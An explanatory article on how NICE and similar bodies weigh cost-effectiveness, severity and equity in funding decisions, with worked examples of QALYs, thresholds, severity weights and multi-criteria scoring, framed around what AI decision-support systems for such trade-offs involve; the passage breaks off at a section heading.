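# Lessons from health technology assessment for AI decision support on value trade-offs

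## What does a public body trade off when it decides what to fund?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal evaluation of a treatment's benefits, costs and wider effects to help a health system decide whether to fund it. The "technology" can be a medicine, a device, a test, a vaccine or a way of organising a service. The field began in the 1970s in the United States, where the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, published its first report on the subject in 1976. Many countries now have a public body that does this work. England's is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999. Its committees hear from patients, carers and clinicians as well as economists. If they recommend a treatment, the National Health Service (NHS) must normally fund it within three months, according to the methods manual by NICE (2026).

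NICE works within a budget it does not set. If the NHS spends £12 million on a new medicine, it cannot spend that money on cancer screening or hip operations. Some patients who would have benefited from those services go without, and usually nobody can identify them. A committee also has to decide whether it matters who gains, for instance whether an extra year of life should count for more when the patient is gravely ill or comes from a poor district. AI systems can now do parts of this work, from running the economic model to drafting the advice, and some of those parts involve judgements about how much weight to give different people's health.

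### Measuring health and its price

Comparing a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis takes a unit that covers both longer life and better life. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY): one year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer time at lower quality. Analysts place quality of life on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead, and multiply by time:

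QALYs = quality of life × years lived at that quality

Someone who lives five years at a quality weight of 0.6 has 3 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.7 for those five years brings the total to 3.5, and the gain of 0.5 counts the same as an extra half year of life in full health. Multiplying years by quality assumes, among other things, that people would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health however long they had left. NICE accepts that this assumption does not always hold and asks for evidence where it doesn't.

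To produce the quality scores, patients or their carers describe the patient's state of health, preferably on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and a representative sample of the UK population supplies the value of each state. Researchers ask thousands of members of the public to judge how good or bad different states would be, and turn the answers into numbers (NICE, 2025).

With health in a single unit, an analyst can put a price on it. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, compared with current care:

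ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

A medicine that costs £12,000 more than current care and gains 0.5 QALYs has an ICER of £24,000 per QALY. An agency compares this with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per QALY that it normally considers good value. In April 2026, NICE (2026) announced that its standard threshold range had risen from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The government decided on the increase. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold starts at £100,000 per QALY.

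The range affects how a committee must justify its decision, but it is not an automatic cut-off. If the ICER is below £25,000, the committee normally recommends the treatment and must cite doubts about the modelling or the estimate if it refuses. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must refer explicitly to how certain the ICER is, to benefits not captured by the QALY and to effects on health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs a stronger case on the same grounds as the ICER rises.

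### Opportunity cost and net health benefit

Why £30,000, say, and not £10,000 or £100,000? NICE's answer is that the right limit is the opportunity cost: the health other patients lose because the NHS spends the money here. Suppose the health service gives up one QALY for every £30,000 it takes out of existing care. A new treatment at £40,000 per QALY then destroys more health than it creates, however much good it does for the people who receive it. Net health benefit puts the gain and the loss into one figure:

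Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

For a treatment that adds both cost and QALYs, net health benefit is positive exactly when the ICER is below the threshold, so the two measures always agree on whether to fund a single treatment. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* describes a practice that still tends to focus on the ICER, although net health benefit expresses the health gained in excess of the health given up. Because an ICER looks like a price, it is easy to forget that funding the treatment also means other patients lose some health.

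A ratio can also be misleading. A treatment that saves £9,000 per patient but loses 0.2 QALYs has an ICER of £45,000, the same as one that costs £9,000 more and gains 0.2 QALYs. At a threshold of £30,000, the cheaper treatment frees enough money to gain 0.3 QALYs elsewhere, a net gain of 0.1, while the more expensive one produces a net loss of 0.1. NICE considers net health benefit particularly informative in such cases, and when several treatments compete or the differences between them are small.

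All this depends on the threshold being a fair estimate of what the NHS gives up, which there is good reason to doubt. NICE itself says it lacks complete information on the costs and benefits of every service that a new treatment might displace. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, point out that the original £20,000–£30,000 range came from deliberation, before any measurements existed. Later studies estimate that the NHS spends about £13,000 to produce one more QALY, and several methods and data sources give figures well below NICE's range. Estimates of this kind imply that the new drugs the UK funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of around 1.25 million QALYs. The same editorial cites an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about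 4,500 additional deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually. That is a little over £8,000 per lost QALY rather than £13,000, so the size of the harm is less certain than its direction. Most of the people harmed would never know, because a patient who waits longer for a scan cannot trace the delay to a medicine approved for somebody else.

The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, argues instead that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, including public aims beyond health such as attracting innovation and supporting economic growth. OHE adds in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that elected ministers should arguably control the number for that reason. A government may choose to pay £35,000 for a QALY to please an industry or secure a trade deal, and it has a better claim than economists to make that choice. But extra cost divided by such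 a threshold no longer estimates the health that other patients lose, so calling the result "net health benefit" presents a policy preference as a measurement.

### Three treatments at £30,000 per QALY

In a hypothetical case, an agency uses a threshold of £30,000, the middle of NICE's present range, and treats it as the true opportunity cost. It is considering three treatments, each for 1,000 patients. Treatment A has no special claim based on severity or deprivation, B is for a severe condition, and C is for a condition concentrated in deprived areas.

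| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per patient | £12,000 | £16,000 | £12,800 |
| QALYs gained per patient | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ICER (£ per QALY) | £24,000 | £40,000 | £32,000 |
| QALYs gained by 1,000 patients | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| QALYs other patients lose | 400 | 533 | 427 |
| Net health benefit (QALYs) | +100 | −133 | −27 |

Treating 1,000 patients with B at £16,000 each costs £16 million. At £30,000 per QALY, that money would have produced 533 QALYs in other services. B's patients gain 400, so the population has a net loss of 133 QALYs. C causes a much smaller net loss, and A produces a net gain.

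An agency can calculate everything correctly and still reach the wrong answer if its threshold is wrong. NICE asks for net health benefit at thresholds of both £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. Treatment C loses 112 QALYs at the lower threshold and gains 34 at the higher, while A gains at both (20 and 157) and B loses at both (240 and 57). At the £13,000 that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues favour, all three treatments reduce total health, and A's gain of 100 QALYs at £30,000 becomes a loss of 423.

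The bottom row of the table depends on a value judgement, even though it may look like a neutral result. It subtracts one group's QALYs from another's, which requires a rate of exchange between them. The table uses a rate of one for one, so a QALY counts equally whoever gains it. NICE adopts this position openly. Its reference case, the standard set of methods that every full cost-utility analysis must include, gives an additional QALY the same weight whatever the other characteristics of the person receiving it, except in specific circumstances. The manual lists this rule under "equity considerations".

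Weighting all QALYs equally ranks nobody's health above anybody else's. It also protects the anonymous patients who lose services, since they cannot send a representative to the committee. The objection is that equal QALYs can go to people in very unequal positions. Someone who faces an early death whatever happens may have a stronger claim to the next half-year of good health than someone with four healthy decades ahead, and equal weighting cannot reflect that. An agency that uses equal weights is therefore still making a value judgement.

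### Efficiency, severity and equity

Efficiency here means getting the greatest total health from the available money, whoever receives it. Net health benefit with equal weights is its measure.

Severity is a reason to give priority to patients who lose the most health to their condition. NICE defines it as the future health that people with a condition lose under standard NHS care, including existing treatments. By this definition, a disease becomes less severe once a good treatment for it is in routine use, even though its biology has not changed.

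Equity here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. It concerns how health is distributed across social groups, particularly whether a decision reduces or increases the health gap between deprived and better-off people. NICE considers this separately from its legal duties on equality and human rights, which apply regardless.

Treatment B involves a trade-off between efficiency and severity. If it is funded, severely ill people gain 400 QALYs and other patients lose 533. NICE allows its committees to recommend such a treatment, arguing that there is an ethical reason to value these gains more highly, and since 2022 it has used a severity modifier that multiplies them. Treatment C involves a trade-off between efficiency and equity. Other patients lose 27 more QALYs than C's patients gain, but the people who benefit live mostly in areas where health is already worse. Many people who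 would reject B might accept C simply because the net loss is smaller.

Severity and equity are both kinds of fairness, but they can favour different treatments. Suppose the agency has £16 million, enough for B or C but not both. B's condition might affect rich and poor alike, or mainly people with the means to reach a specialist and get a diagnosis. C's condition might be milder but far more common in poor districts. Funding B would then help the worst-off individuals without narrowing the gap between groups, while funding C would narrow the gap without helping the sickest patients. Sometimes one treatment serves both values. Sickle cell disease is a serious inherited illness that in England mostly affects Black people, and NICE cites the recent gene-editing therapy for it as an example of accepting a higher price where health inequalities are significant.

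All three conflicts are harder to resolve because some of the 533 QALYs that B displaces may come from people who are also severely ill or poor. The money could come out of cancer care as easily as out of minor surgery. An agency that gives extra weight to B's patients, but none to equally sick patients who lose care, favours whoever happens to have a new treatment under review, and the data needed to avoid this rarely exist.

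### Four jobs for an AI system

Public bodies are working out how to use AI in this field. Regulation and guidance are limited for many potential uses in the public sector, according to *Care and consideration* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2026), a report written with NICE about AI tools for NICE's internal processes. When an AI system supports a funding decision for which people remain responsible, it may calculate, present, recommend or elicit values. One product can do several of these in a single answer, which makes it harder to see where a judgement was made.

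Even calculation, which looks like the safest of the four, involves value choices, because a system that computes an ICER by NICE's methods adopts choices NICE has already made. It counts costs to the NHS and social services but leaves out lost earnings. It discounts future costs and health at 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained in 20 years counts for about half of one gained today. For some treatments that can cure, NICE values future benefits differently, and the NHS pays prices about 10% higher on average as a result. The quality-of-life scores are also a choice. In August 2026, after NICE switched to a newer version of the EQ-5D and its values, Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve quality of life without extending it. Lamb writes for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical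 Industry, which has an obvious interest, but a medicine can indeed cross the threshold with no change in what it does for patients. A system that only calculates should follow the agency's choices and list them, so that a committee can see which ones change the result.

Presenting results involves judgement even when every number is right. An AI system could describe C as costing slightly more than the threshold, as bringing 400 QALYs to people with a disease associated with deprived areas, or as leaving the population 27 QALYs worse off. All three descriptions are accurate, but a committee might well vote differently depending on which one it saw. An established format that NICE calls cost-consequence analysis lists costs and outcomes in separate categories, without adding them up or weighting them. This avoids hiding a conflict inside a total, although somebody still has to choose the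 categories and their order. When a committee gives some QALYs extra weight, NICE wants net health benefit reported both with and without the weighting, so that the health other patients lose remains visible.

A recommendation on B settles the conflict. Recommending B means valuing 400 QALYs for its patients above 533 for everyone else, even if the system never states this. Rejecting B for its negative net health benefit gives severity no extra weight. If the system applies a rule the agency has published, the judgement is the agency's and people can argue with it. But a system that reasons freely from a description of the case may use a weight that nobody chose or can identify. This problem is more pressing because NICE refuses to set an automatic cut-off. C's ICER of £32,000 is within the current range, where the committee has to reason about uncertainty, missed benefits and inequality,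 so comparing the ICER with a threshold won't produce an answer.

Eliciting values means asking people what matters to them and turning their answers into something decision-makers can use. The public survey behind the QALY's quality scores is a national example, and an AI system could run similar interviews with citizens or committee members. The results depend on who is asked, because someone living with a condition may rate it quite differently from someone imagining it. They also depend on the question. "Should the NHS pay for this treatment for very sick people?" will probably draw more support for B than "Should the NHS take 533 QALYs from other patients to give these patients 400?" Somebody then has to combine answers that disagree. An average weight of 1.3 for the severely ill could mean that everyone wants to give them slightly more priority, or that most people want to give them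 none and a minority want to give them a great deal.

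## How have NICE and similar bodies given extra weight to severe illness?

For most of its first decade, NICE valued every QALY equally. In 2009 it made an exception for people close to death, and in 2022 it replaced that exception with one for severe illness more generally. In between, it designed a more ambitious scheme, consulted on it and dropped it. Each time, NICE had to decide who counts as severely ill and how much more their health should count. It now has a workable way to decide who qualifies, but the size of the extra weight still comes from the 2009 rule.

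### Extra weight at the end of life

Under the 2009 rule, a treatment qualified if its patients normally had less than 24 months to live and it extended their lives by at least three months compared with existing NHS care. At first, it also had to be for a small group of patients. A committee could then recommend it at up to about £50,000 per QALY, when the usual range was £20,000 to £30,000 (NICE, 2014). This is equivalent to multiplying the QALYs gained by about 1.7 measured from the top of that range, or by 2.5 measured from the bottom. Both weights appear in the arguments that followed.

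Most of the treatments that benefited were for cancer. *NICE's new methods* cites an estimate that the drugs NICE approved under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gained 12,401 QALYs a year for patients with late-stage cancer, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. The lower figure assumes that the roughly £550 million a year spent on these drugs would have produced one QALY elsewhere for every £30,000, and the higher figure assumes one for every £20,000. Counting each QALY gained 1.7 times raises the gain to about 21,100, which exceeds the lower loss but not the higher one. The losses may therefore have outweighed the gains even with the extra weight the rule gave to these patients.

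Its fixed limits also had odd effects. Suppose one drug gives a dying patient two extra months in good health, and another gives three extra months in slightly worse health. Only the three-month drug qualifies, and the extra weight applies to all three months, so NICE would value the first two months more highly on the drug that leaves the patient in worse health. The limits ignored quality of life too. Someone with three years left in severe pain did not qualify, while someone with 18 comfortable months left did, even if the person in pain had fewer QALYs left.

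### The scheme NICE dropped in 2014

In July 2013 the Department of Health asked NICE for a simple system of weights for "burden of illness", which would include end-of-life cases, and for a way to count a treatment's wider benefits to society. NICE published its proposals, known as value-based assessment, in March 2014. They would have abolished the separate end-of-life rule and assessed every condition by two measures of lost health. Proportional shortfall, the share of expected future QALYs that patients lose to their condition under current care, represented the burden of illness. Absolute shortfall, the number of QALYs they lose, represented the condition's wider impact on society. All the considerations together could raise the weight to at most 2.5, which kept the old ceiling of £50,000 but extended it to any kind of illness.

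More than 900 comments came in from 121 organisations and individuals. Raftery, in *NICE and value based pricing*, listed the answers to the six consultation questions:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does proportional shortfall reflect the burden of illness? | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Is absolute shortfall a reasonable proxy for wider societal impact? | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Is 2.5 a reasonable maximum weight? | 12% | 13% | 73% |
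| Should each consideration have its own weight? | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Would the proposals improve consistency, predictability and transparency? | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| Would they create risks? | 100% | | |

Raftery, a health economist who had followed NICE for years, knew of no other consultation questions that respondents had rejected so heavily. The 79% is less clearly a rejection, because NICE had proposed one overall ceiling rather than separate weights. The figures also don't measure public opinion, since the life science industry and patient groups each made up about a third of the respondents and both had a lot to gain or lose.

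Absolute shortfall caused the most alarm. It tends to favour young patients because they have more years to lose, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE puts brakes on its planned overhaul of drugs evaluation processes* (2014) reported widespread concern about age discrimination. Respondents also objected that it would miss the effect of an illness on family and carers, even though it was meant to measure societal impact. By contrast, some complained that burden of illness could disadvantage younger people and heavily favour terminal disease. Most respondents wanted to keep the end-of-life rule until NICE could show that a replacement would lead to similar outcomes. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) called the loss of the rule unacceptable.

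According to Raftery, the Department of Health's own reply was decisive. The Department had asked NICE to absorb the end-of-life rule into a new system, but now wanted to keep the rule, with a maximum weight of 2.5 for treatments that met its criteria and 1.5 for everything else. In September 2014 NICE's board found no agreement among respondents and left its methods unchanged. It argued that any change should be part of a wider review of how the NHS evaluates and adopts new treatments. The idea of measuring severity by shortfall survived because more people had accepted proportional shortfall, at least in part, than had rejected it.

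### Measuring severity by lost health

NICE returned to both measures when it introduced the severity modifier in January 2022, but dropped the claim that absolute shortfall stands for effects on society. Both now measure how much health patients lose. The formulas appear in a guide for the people who do the calculations, by Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*:

Absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected under current care

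Proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

To calculate the shortfall, an analyst starts with the patients' average age and the proportion who are women. National life tables and a health survey give the QALYs people of that age and sex can expect. The appraisal's economic model gives the QALYs the patients can expect under current care. The analyst discounts both at 3.5% a year, even in appraisals where the committee accepts a lower rate for other purposes. In Wailoo's example, the patients are 62 on average and a third are women. People of the same age and sex can expect 11.96 QALYs and the patients can expect 6.03, so the absolute shortfall is 5.93 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.50.

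| Weight on QALYs gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

Whichever measure gives the higher weight applies, and a value exactly on a cut-off gets the higher weight. The 62-year-olds in the example lose half their remaining health but receive no extra weight.

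Some of the technical choices involve value judgements. The calculation counts only future health, so someone who has been ill for 20 years is treated as no worse off than someone who fell ill yesterday with the same prospects. It leaves out the health of carers. It also assumes that, without the condition, patients would live as long as other people of their age and sex. Wailoo points out that this exaggerates severity when a condition mainly affects poorer people, whose life expectancy is lower anyway. Treatment C's patients would therefore look somewhat sicker than they are. Wailoo considers this acceptable for now, but it would need attention if NICE gave explicit weight to deprivation, because the same disadvantage might then count twice.

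NICE uses both absolute and proportional shortfall partly because they treat age differently. A group of five-year-olds can have more than 12 QALYs left under current care and still qualify for the 1.2 weight by absolute shortfall, because healthy children can expect so many more. By about 62, even a healthy person has fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so patients older than that can rarely qualify by absolute shortfall, but they can still qualify by proportional shortfall. Below the age of 55, proportional shortfall doesn't change who qualifies for the 1.2 weight, because anyone who loses 85% of their remaining health has also lost at least 12 QALYs. These ages are based on the quality-of-life values that NICE used until August 2026, and the newer values shift them slightly.

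Other countries have based their rules on a single measure. The Dutch health care institute, Zorginstituut Nederland, chose proportional shortfall. In 2015 it set ceilings of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY, with the highest for conditions that take more than about 70% of a patient's remaining health. Norway's government chose absolute shortfall in a 2016 white paper on priority setting, so the acceptable cost rises with the number of good years lost. A child who loses 20 of 25 expected QALYs and a 75-year-old who loses 7 of 7.5 would both fall in the top Dutch band, with shortfalls of 80% and 93%. The Norwegian approach would rank the child far ahead. NICE would give the child a weight of 1.7 and the older patient 1.2.

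### Where the weights came from

Before the change, NICE looked for evidence of what the public wanted. Its *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2022) concluded that people favour treatment for severe disease, and that there was little sign of a special preference for treatment at the end of life. But NICE found hardly any research on how much health people would be willing to take from other patients to help the severely ill, so it had no evidence from which to derive a weight.

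NICE redistributed the weight it was already giving under its end-of-life rule. Analysts calculated the shortfall in each of 364 decisions from 2011 to 2019, then chose cut-offs and weights that would keep the average weight per decision about the same, which NICE called "opportunity cost neutral". More than one scheme met this condition, and NICE consulted on two. The first had weights of 1.2 and 1.7. The second had weights of 1.25 and 1.5, which would have given less to the few most severe conditions and more to the larger group below them. At a threshold of £30,000, the lower weight allowed a cost of £36,000 per QALY in the first scheme and £37,500 in the second, and the higher weight allowed about £50,000 in the first and £45,000 in the second. Severity was among the proposals that divided respondents most, according to NICE's *Methods proposals second consultation response*, and NICE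 chose the first scheme.

NICE had a practical reason to hold the total weight steady. It may not adopt methods that raise costs unless the Department of Health and Social Care agrees, and a more generous modifier would have taken more care away from other patients. But the old total is a weak basis for the new one. NICE was replacing the end-of-life rule because it had found little public support for it, so there is no obvious reason why the total weight given under that rule should be right for severity. "Neutral" also means only that the new rule should displace no more health than the old one, which probably displaced a lot. NICE acknowledged that the right weight could be lower, the same or higher. It has since held a public dialogue on severe disease, and a larger study of preferences is due in 2027.

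The threshold increase of April 2026 made the modifier more generous without changing the weights. At the top of the threshold range, the amount that a weight of 1.7 justifies paying for an unweighted QALY rose from £51,000 to £59,500.

### Who gets more and who gets less

*Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* (Wailoo, 2024) introduces a study of why fewer treatments than NICE had expected qualified for extra weight in the severity modifier's first year. Some decisions, including one on the cancer drug Enhertu, drew the attention of Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee. The fullest analysis so far is *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 555 decisions from 2009 to 2024, 464 before the modifier and 91 after it, and had access to the confidential figures behind them. NICE funded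 the work and employs four of the six authors.

The modifier applies to more treatments than the old rule did, but often at a lower weight. About 35% of decisions now carry extra weight, compared with 18% before. Of the 91 later decisions, 22 would probably have met the end-of-life criteria. Seven of those received a weight of 1.7, the most they could have had under the old rule, and fourteen received 1.2. The other, for a combination of dabrafenib and trametinib in lung cancer, received no extra weight because its proportional shortfall was just under 0.85, though NICE still recommended it.

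Many dropped to 1.2 because a weight of 1.7 now requires a proportional shortfall of at least 0.95, which patients can miss even with less than two years to live. Suppose people in their early sixties could expect 12.5 QALYs without their cancer. To reach a shortfall of 0.95, they can have no more than 0.625 QALYs left under current care, which is ten months at a quality of 0.75. Patients with 18 months to live at a quality of 0.7 have about 1.05 QALYs left, a shortfall of about 0.92. A committee could have weighted their gains by 1.7 under the old rule but can use only 1.2 under the new one.

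Of the 69 decisions outside the end-of-life criteria, 11 gained extra weight, three of them at 1.7. They included treatments for cystic fibrosis, hepatitis D, and some leukaemias and gliomas. In the earlier decisions, patients who met the end-of-life criteria were 59 on average, and no group had an average age below 37 except in one appraisal of a drug for babies and young children. The only patients in those decisions with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs were under 20. Children and young adults, who almost never received extra weight before, can now receive it.

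### Did the average stay the same?

Wailoo and colleagues found a mean weight of 1.116 before the change and 1.125 after it, a difference well within chance. The earlier figure needs care, because it is what the 464 older decisions would have received under the severity modifier, not what they did receive. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) fills in the rest:

| Decisions | Rule | Mean weight |
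|---|---|---|
| 464 before 2022 | End of life, as used | 1.122 |
| 464 before 2022 | Severity, applied afterwards | 1.116 |
| 91 from 2022 to 2024 | Severity, as used | 1.125 |
| 91 from 2022 to 2024 | End of life, estimated | 1.169 |

The change was neutral by NICE's test, since 1.125 is almost the same as 1.122. But if NICE had kept the old rule, the newer decisions would have averaged about 1.169. Of those decisions, 24% concerned people near death, compared with 17.5% in the older set. Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson (2024), in *Understanding the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Severity Premium*, found the end-of-life premium in as many as a third of the data points from appraisals published between 2020 and 2022. NICE thinks 1.169 is probably too high, because its staff had to guess which treatments would have met the old criteria. Even so, the severity modifier seems to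 give about as much extra weight as the old rule did in the past, but less than the old rule would give now.

The result also depends on whether one counts appraisals or decisions, since a single appraisal can contain several decisions, for instance for different groups of patients. The ABPI counts appraisals, and on that basis NICE's own figures fall from 1.157 under the old rule to 1.102 under the new one. NICE prefers to count decisions because it designed the modifier that way. Neither method accounts for how many patients a treatment has or how much it costs. A drug for 50 people affects the average as much as a drug for 5,000, so nobody has yet shown that the change was neutral in money or in health. NICE also had only 91 decisions under the new rule, and it estimates that it would need more than 400 to detect a difference of 0.05. For roughly a third of the decisions before 2022, analysts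 could not calculate a shortfall.

In September 2024, NICE's board decided to leave the modifier unchanged, and to investigate should the running average fall below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. *Reviewing the impact of the updated NICE health technology evaluation manual*, from the industry body ABPI, called for lower cut-offs until better research is available. NICE replied that changing the modifier on the basis of the ABPI's figures would raise costs, which it cannot do without the Department's agreement. It added that it had recommended 20 of the 22 treatments of the end-of-life type. This is some reassurance for patients, but a high approval rate doesn't prove that the lower weight had no effect, because companies can lower their prices to get a drug approved.

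### Treatment B on either side of a cut-off

Treatment B, the hypothetical treatment for a severe condition, gains 400 QALYs for its 1,000 patients and costs other patients 533. Suppose its patients could expect 12.5 QALYs without the condition, about what people in their early sixties have ahead of them. The weight then depends on how much health current care gives them:

| | Current care gives 0.63 QALYs | Current care gives 0.62 QALYs |
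|---|---|---|
| Absolute shortfall | 11.87 | 11.88 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.9496 | 0.9504 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Weighted QALYs gained | 480 | 680 |
| QALYs other patients lose | 533 | 533 |
| Weighted net health benefit | −53 | +147 |

A difference of 0.01 QALYs is less than four days in full health. No economic model can estimate a patient's future that precisely, yet this difference moves the result by 200 weighted QALYs and changes its sign. It also changes the ICER. B costs £40,000 per QALY before weighting, about £33,300 with a weight of 1.2, and about £23,500 with a weight of 1.7. At £33,300 the committee must give specific reasons for accepting the treatment, and at £23,500 it would normally recommend it. The unweighted net health benefit is −133 in both cases.

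The break-even weight, at which the decision would change, is 533 ÷ 400, or about 1.33. This lies between NICE's two weights, so the decision depends on whether the shortfall is above or below 0.95. An analyst or an AI system that reported only "+147" would not show a committee this dependence. The break-even weight for B also varies with the cost-effectiveness threshold. It is 1.6 at £25,000 per QALY and 1.14 at £35,000, where even the lower of NICE's weights would be enough.

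The company has an interest in a low estimate of what current care achieves, because this increases the shortfall and usually the apparent gain from the new treatment too.

### A new questionnaire moves the line

Something very similar happened when analysts tested the newer quality-of-life values that NICE adopted in August 2026. The older questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, asks patients to choose from three levels of difficulty in areas such as mobility and pain. The newer EQ-5D-5L offers five. Its value set, the table that turns answers into quality scores, comes from a recent survey of the UK public. In *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) recalculated the shortfall for 39 past decisions, and for 18 more that qualified for extra weight or came close.

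The weight changed in one decision from each group. For regorafenib, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, proportional shortfall fell from 0.953 to 0.948 and the weight from 1.7 to 1.2, although nothing about the patients or the drug had changed. For nusinersen, used to treat the later-onset form of spinal muscular atrophy, a rare genetic disease, absolute shortfall fell from 18.6 to 14.8 QALYs, which also cut the weight from 1.7 to 1.2. These patients were four years old on average. Shortfalls tended to fall most for conditions that affect the young, but two changed weights are far too few to show that young patients will systematically lose out.

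The new values have a much bigger effect on ICERs than on severity weights. They place most states of ill health closer to full health, which makes an extra year of life in imperfect health worth more and an improvement in quality of life worth less. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reported that, across the same 39 decisions, the median ICER fell by 12% for cancer drugs and rose by 59% for drugs that improve quality of life without extending life in other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis. NICE warns that the 59% figure comes from only 11 ICERs, most with very small QALY gains, and expects little harm to patients' access because a modest price cut could offset the increase. The change applies only to appraisals that began after the update.

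For people with long-term conditions that do not shorten life, this could matter more than anything in the severity rules. Many of them have a proportional shortfall well below 0.85. One of the 39 decisions concerned secukinumab for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. The patients' absolute shortfall nearly halved, from 6.4 QALYs to 3.4, but they had not qualified for extra weight even at the higher figure, so a committee that looked only at the severity weight would miss the change.

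### Steps or a sliding scale

A sliding scale would remove the jump. NICE already uses one for treatments of very rare diseases, although the weight depends on the size of the benefit rather than the severity of the illness. The weight is 1 for a gain of up to 10 QALYs per patient and rises evenly to 3 at 30 QALYs, so a gain of 20 gets a weight of 2.

A similar approach to severity might start the weight at 1 when patients lose 80% of their remaining health and raise it evenly to 1.7 when they lose all of it. B's weight would be about 1.52 if current care gave 0.63 QALYs and 1.53 if it gave 0.62. Its weighted net health benefit would be +76 or +77, respectively, so the four-day difference would have little effect.

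Under NICE's present rule, it makes no difference whether a shortfall is 0.88 or 0.92, so a committee doesn't have to settle which figure is right. On a sliding scale, every small change in the estimate would affect the result, so companies would have a reason to contest it in every severe condition. Most changes in method also leave a condition in the same wide band, which is why the new quality-of-life values altered so few weights. NICE wanted levels that committees, patients and companies could all understand, and a table with three rows meets that aim well.

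Fairness still favours a sliding scale. It's hard to justify treating two groups so differently when their prospects are practically the same, and a committee could deal with the extra argument by looking at a range of plausible shortfalls. But someone has to choose the slope, and that choice is as much a value judgement as the steps are. My hypothetical scale turns B from a narrow rejection into a clear acceptance at 0.63 QALYs simply because of where the scale starts.

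### Weighting the health that others lose

The severity modifier multiplies the QALYs that B's patients gain but not the 533 QALYs that other patients lose. Yet the NHS spends a large part of its budget on people approaching death, so cuts to existing services are bound to affect some of them. In 2013 the Department of Health asked NICE to value the benefits of displaced treatments in the same way as those of new ones, but neither the 2014 proposals nor the present modifier does so.

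The calculation is simple once someone supplies an average weight for the displaced QALYs:

Weighted net health benefit = (QALYs gained × patients' weight) − (QALYs lost × average weight of those who lose them)

With B's weight at 1.7, the results are:

| Average weight of displaced QALYs | Weighted net health benefit of B |
|---|---|
| 1 (NICE's present method) | +147 |
| 1.125 (the mean in NICE's recent decisions) | +80 |
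| 1.275 | 0 |
| 1.7 (everyone who loses care is as ill as B's patients) | −227 |

B stops being worthwhile if about 39% of the displaced QALYs belong to people who would qualify for the 1.7 weight and the rest belong to people who would qualify for no extra weight. In the bottom row, funding B takes more health from very ill people than it gives them, which defeats the purpose of the modifier. Treatments with no severity weight, such as A, are also affected. A's net gain of 100 QALYs shrinks to 50 if the health it displaces has an average weight of 1.125.

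The practical objection is that NICE does not know whose care local managers will cut. The figure of 1.125 is only a rough substitute, because new drugs under appraisal may be for much sicker people than the average NHS service treats. But a weight of 1 is also an assumption about the patients who lose care, and it is almost certainly too low if severity deserves extra weight at all. NICE already requires net health benefit to be calculated with and without the modifier. Repeating the calculation with a plausible range of weights on the displaced QALYs would take little extra work and could change the answer for a treatment like B.

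## Why not score every criterion, weight it and add up the points?

The severity modifier weights one consideration and leaves the committee to judge the rest. Some people would rather weight everything that matters, including equity, innovation and safety, and let the total guide the decision. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) covers methods that assess options on several stated criteria. Quantitative MCDA scores each option on each criterion, weights the scores and combines them, usually by adding. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*, a literature review, found 11 studies that suggested MCDA as an alternative to cost-effectiveness analysis. Adding weighted scores is simple enough to do by hand, but it can put a treatment that helps nobody at the top of the list.

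### From criteria to a total

Suppose an agency wants to compare two treatments, D and E. It chooses three criteria (health gain, severity and equity) and sets a scale from 0 to 100 for each. On the health scale, 0 means no gain and 100 means a gain of 1 QALY per patient. On the severity scale, 0 means a trivial condition and 100 means one that takes all of a patient's remaining health. On the equity scale, 0 means no patients live in deprived areas and 100 means all do.

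D gains 0.8 QALYs per patient and scores 80 for health. E gains 0.4 and scores 40, but its patients are sicker and poorer. The committee gives health gain a weight of 50%, and severity and equity 25% each. An analyst then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

| | Weight | D's score | E's score | D's points | E's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health gain | 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
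| Severity | 25% | 20 | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Equity | 25% | 20 | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Total | | | | 50 | 45 |

D wins, and the last step is a sensitivity test of how far that result depends on the weights. If severity and equity split the remaining weight equally, D stays ahead as long as health gain has a weight above about 43%. Committee members who disagree about whether health gain should get 45% or 60% therefore don't need to settle the disagreement, but someone who would give it 35% should prefer E.

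### What a weight of 50% means

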